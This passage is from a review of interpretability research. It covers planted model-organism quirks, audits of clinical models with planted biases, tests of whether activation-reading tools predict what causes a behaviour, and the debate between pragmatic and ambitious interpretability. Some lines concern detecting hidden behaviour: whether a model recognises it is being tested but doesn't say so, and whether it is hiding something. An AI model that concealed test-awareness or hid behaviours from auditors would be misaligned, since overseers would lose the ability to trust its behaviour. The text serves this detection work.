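Most of these tests add a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model, which may make it easier to interpret than a behaviour that develops during ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method was used. Even so, the same interpretability tool could succeed on a quirk trained one way and fail on the same quirk trained another way. Quirks mixed into the model's original training were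 often harder to detect than quirks added afterwards.

Whether an internal tool helps also depends on which behaviour was planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of clinical models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but steering lowered the agent's recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd answers to real users' prompts instead of planting behaviours, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 answers, giving the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, so the misleading names were a cause.

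The test was to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. A language model read the conversation and could consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two systems that describe activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions, for either model tested. The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely a link between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

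The researchers excluded patching and steering because these could come close to running the experiment itself. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations, not against mechanistic interpretability in general. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that predicting causes may require access to weights or circuits.

Developers already use such tools where nobody can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic used them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, as described in its system cards, the documents published with new models. One use was to examine whether a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic hedges most of these findings in the cards. Readers can't tell how often the tools are right on such questions, and the tools' failures on questions with known answers are a reason for caution.

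Interpretability tools are often defended as a good way to suggest hypotheses, which people can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases, including one in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools are good for suggesting hypotheses, but they show that this use also needs to be compared with a baseline.

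### Useful results now or full understanding later?

Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six research orientations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues for the pragmatic approach, which starts from a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. Researchers would turn to a sparse autoencoder or a circuit only if prompting or a probe wasn't good enough. This way they find out quickly when a method doesn't help, whereas they can otherwise spend years improving reconstruction scores that have little to do with usefulness.

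The weakness of testing on stand-in tasks is that researchers must know the right answer to score a method, but people most need interpretability when no other method can supply one. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their own test has this limitation, since anyone able to edit the prompt could run the experiment instead. They argue that success on checkable questions justifies at least some trust in a tool on the others.

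In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the attempt to understand networks fully. He compares it to debugging, where finding the cause of a bug lets a programmer fix it, whereas suppressing the symptoms may let it return in another form. Similarly, methods chosen for known failures may not work on unanticipated ones. Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, for instance by whether they find smaller circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He cites the work on weight-sparse transformers as the main sign of progress.

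The negative results neither refute nor support Gao. Most of the failed tools read representations without tracing the computation, but circuit tracing also failed to help in Zhong and colleagues' test. His case depends on methods that don't yet work on large models. The pragmatic approach is better for someone who has to make a decision about a model today, while the ambitious one is a long-term effort that could help where stand-in tasks are misleading.

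### Which method for which question?

| Question | What to try first | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of this input affected the output? | Change them and rerun the model; use gradient attribution or RelP if there are too many | Both beat latents and circuit tracing in Zhong and colleagues' test |
| Does the model rely on a cue I suspect? | Add or remove the cue | Saliency maps can confirm visible cues but raise false alarms; no comparison with circuits |
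| Does it rely on a cue nobody suspects? | Test it on data from another source, and use maps or latents for ideas | None between saliency maps and sparse autoencoders |
| Do the activations contain a known concept? | A linear probe or a difference of averages | Both generally match or beat latents |
| How can I change the model's behaviour? | A prompt, then fine-tuning | Prompting far outperformed steering with latents in *AxBench* |
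| Is the model hiding something? | Many varied prompts, then internal tools | Prompting did best in Sheshadri and colleagues' test, which had no saliency maps |
| How does the network compute this? | Circuit analysis, with interventions and predictions on new inputs | None, because input attribution doesn't answer this question |
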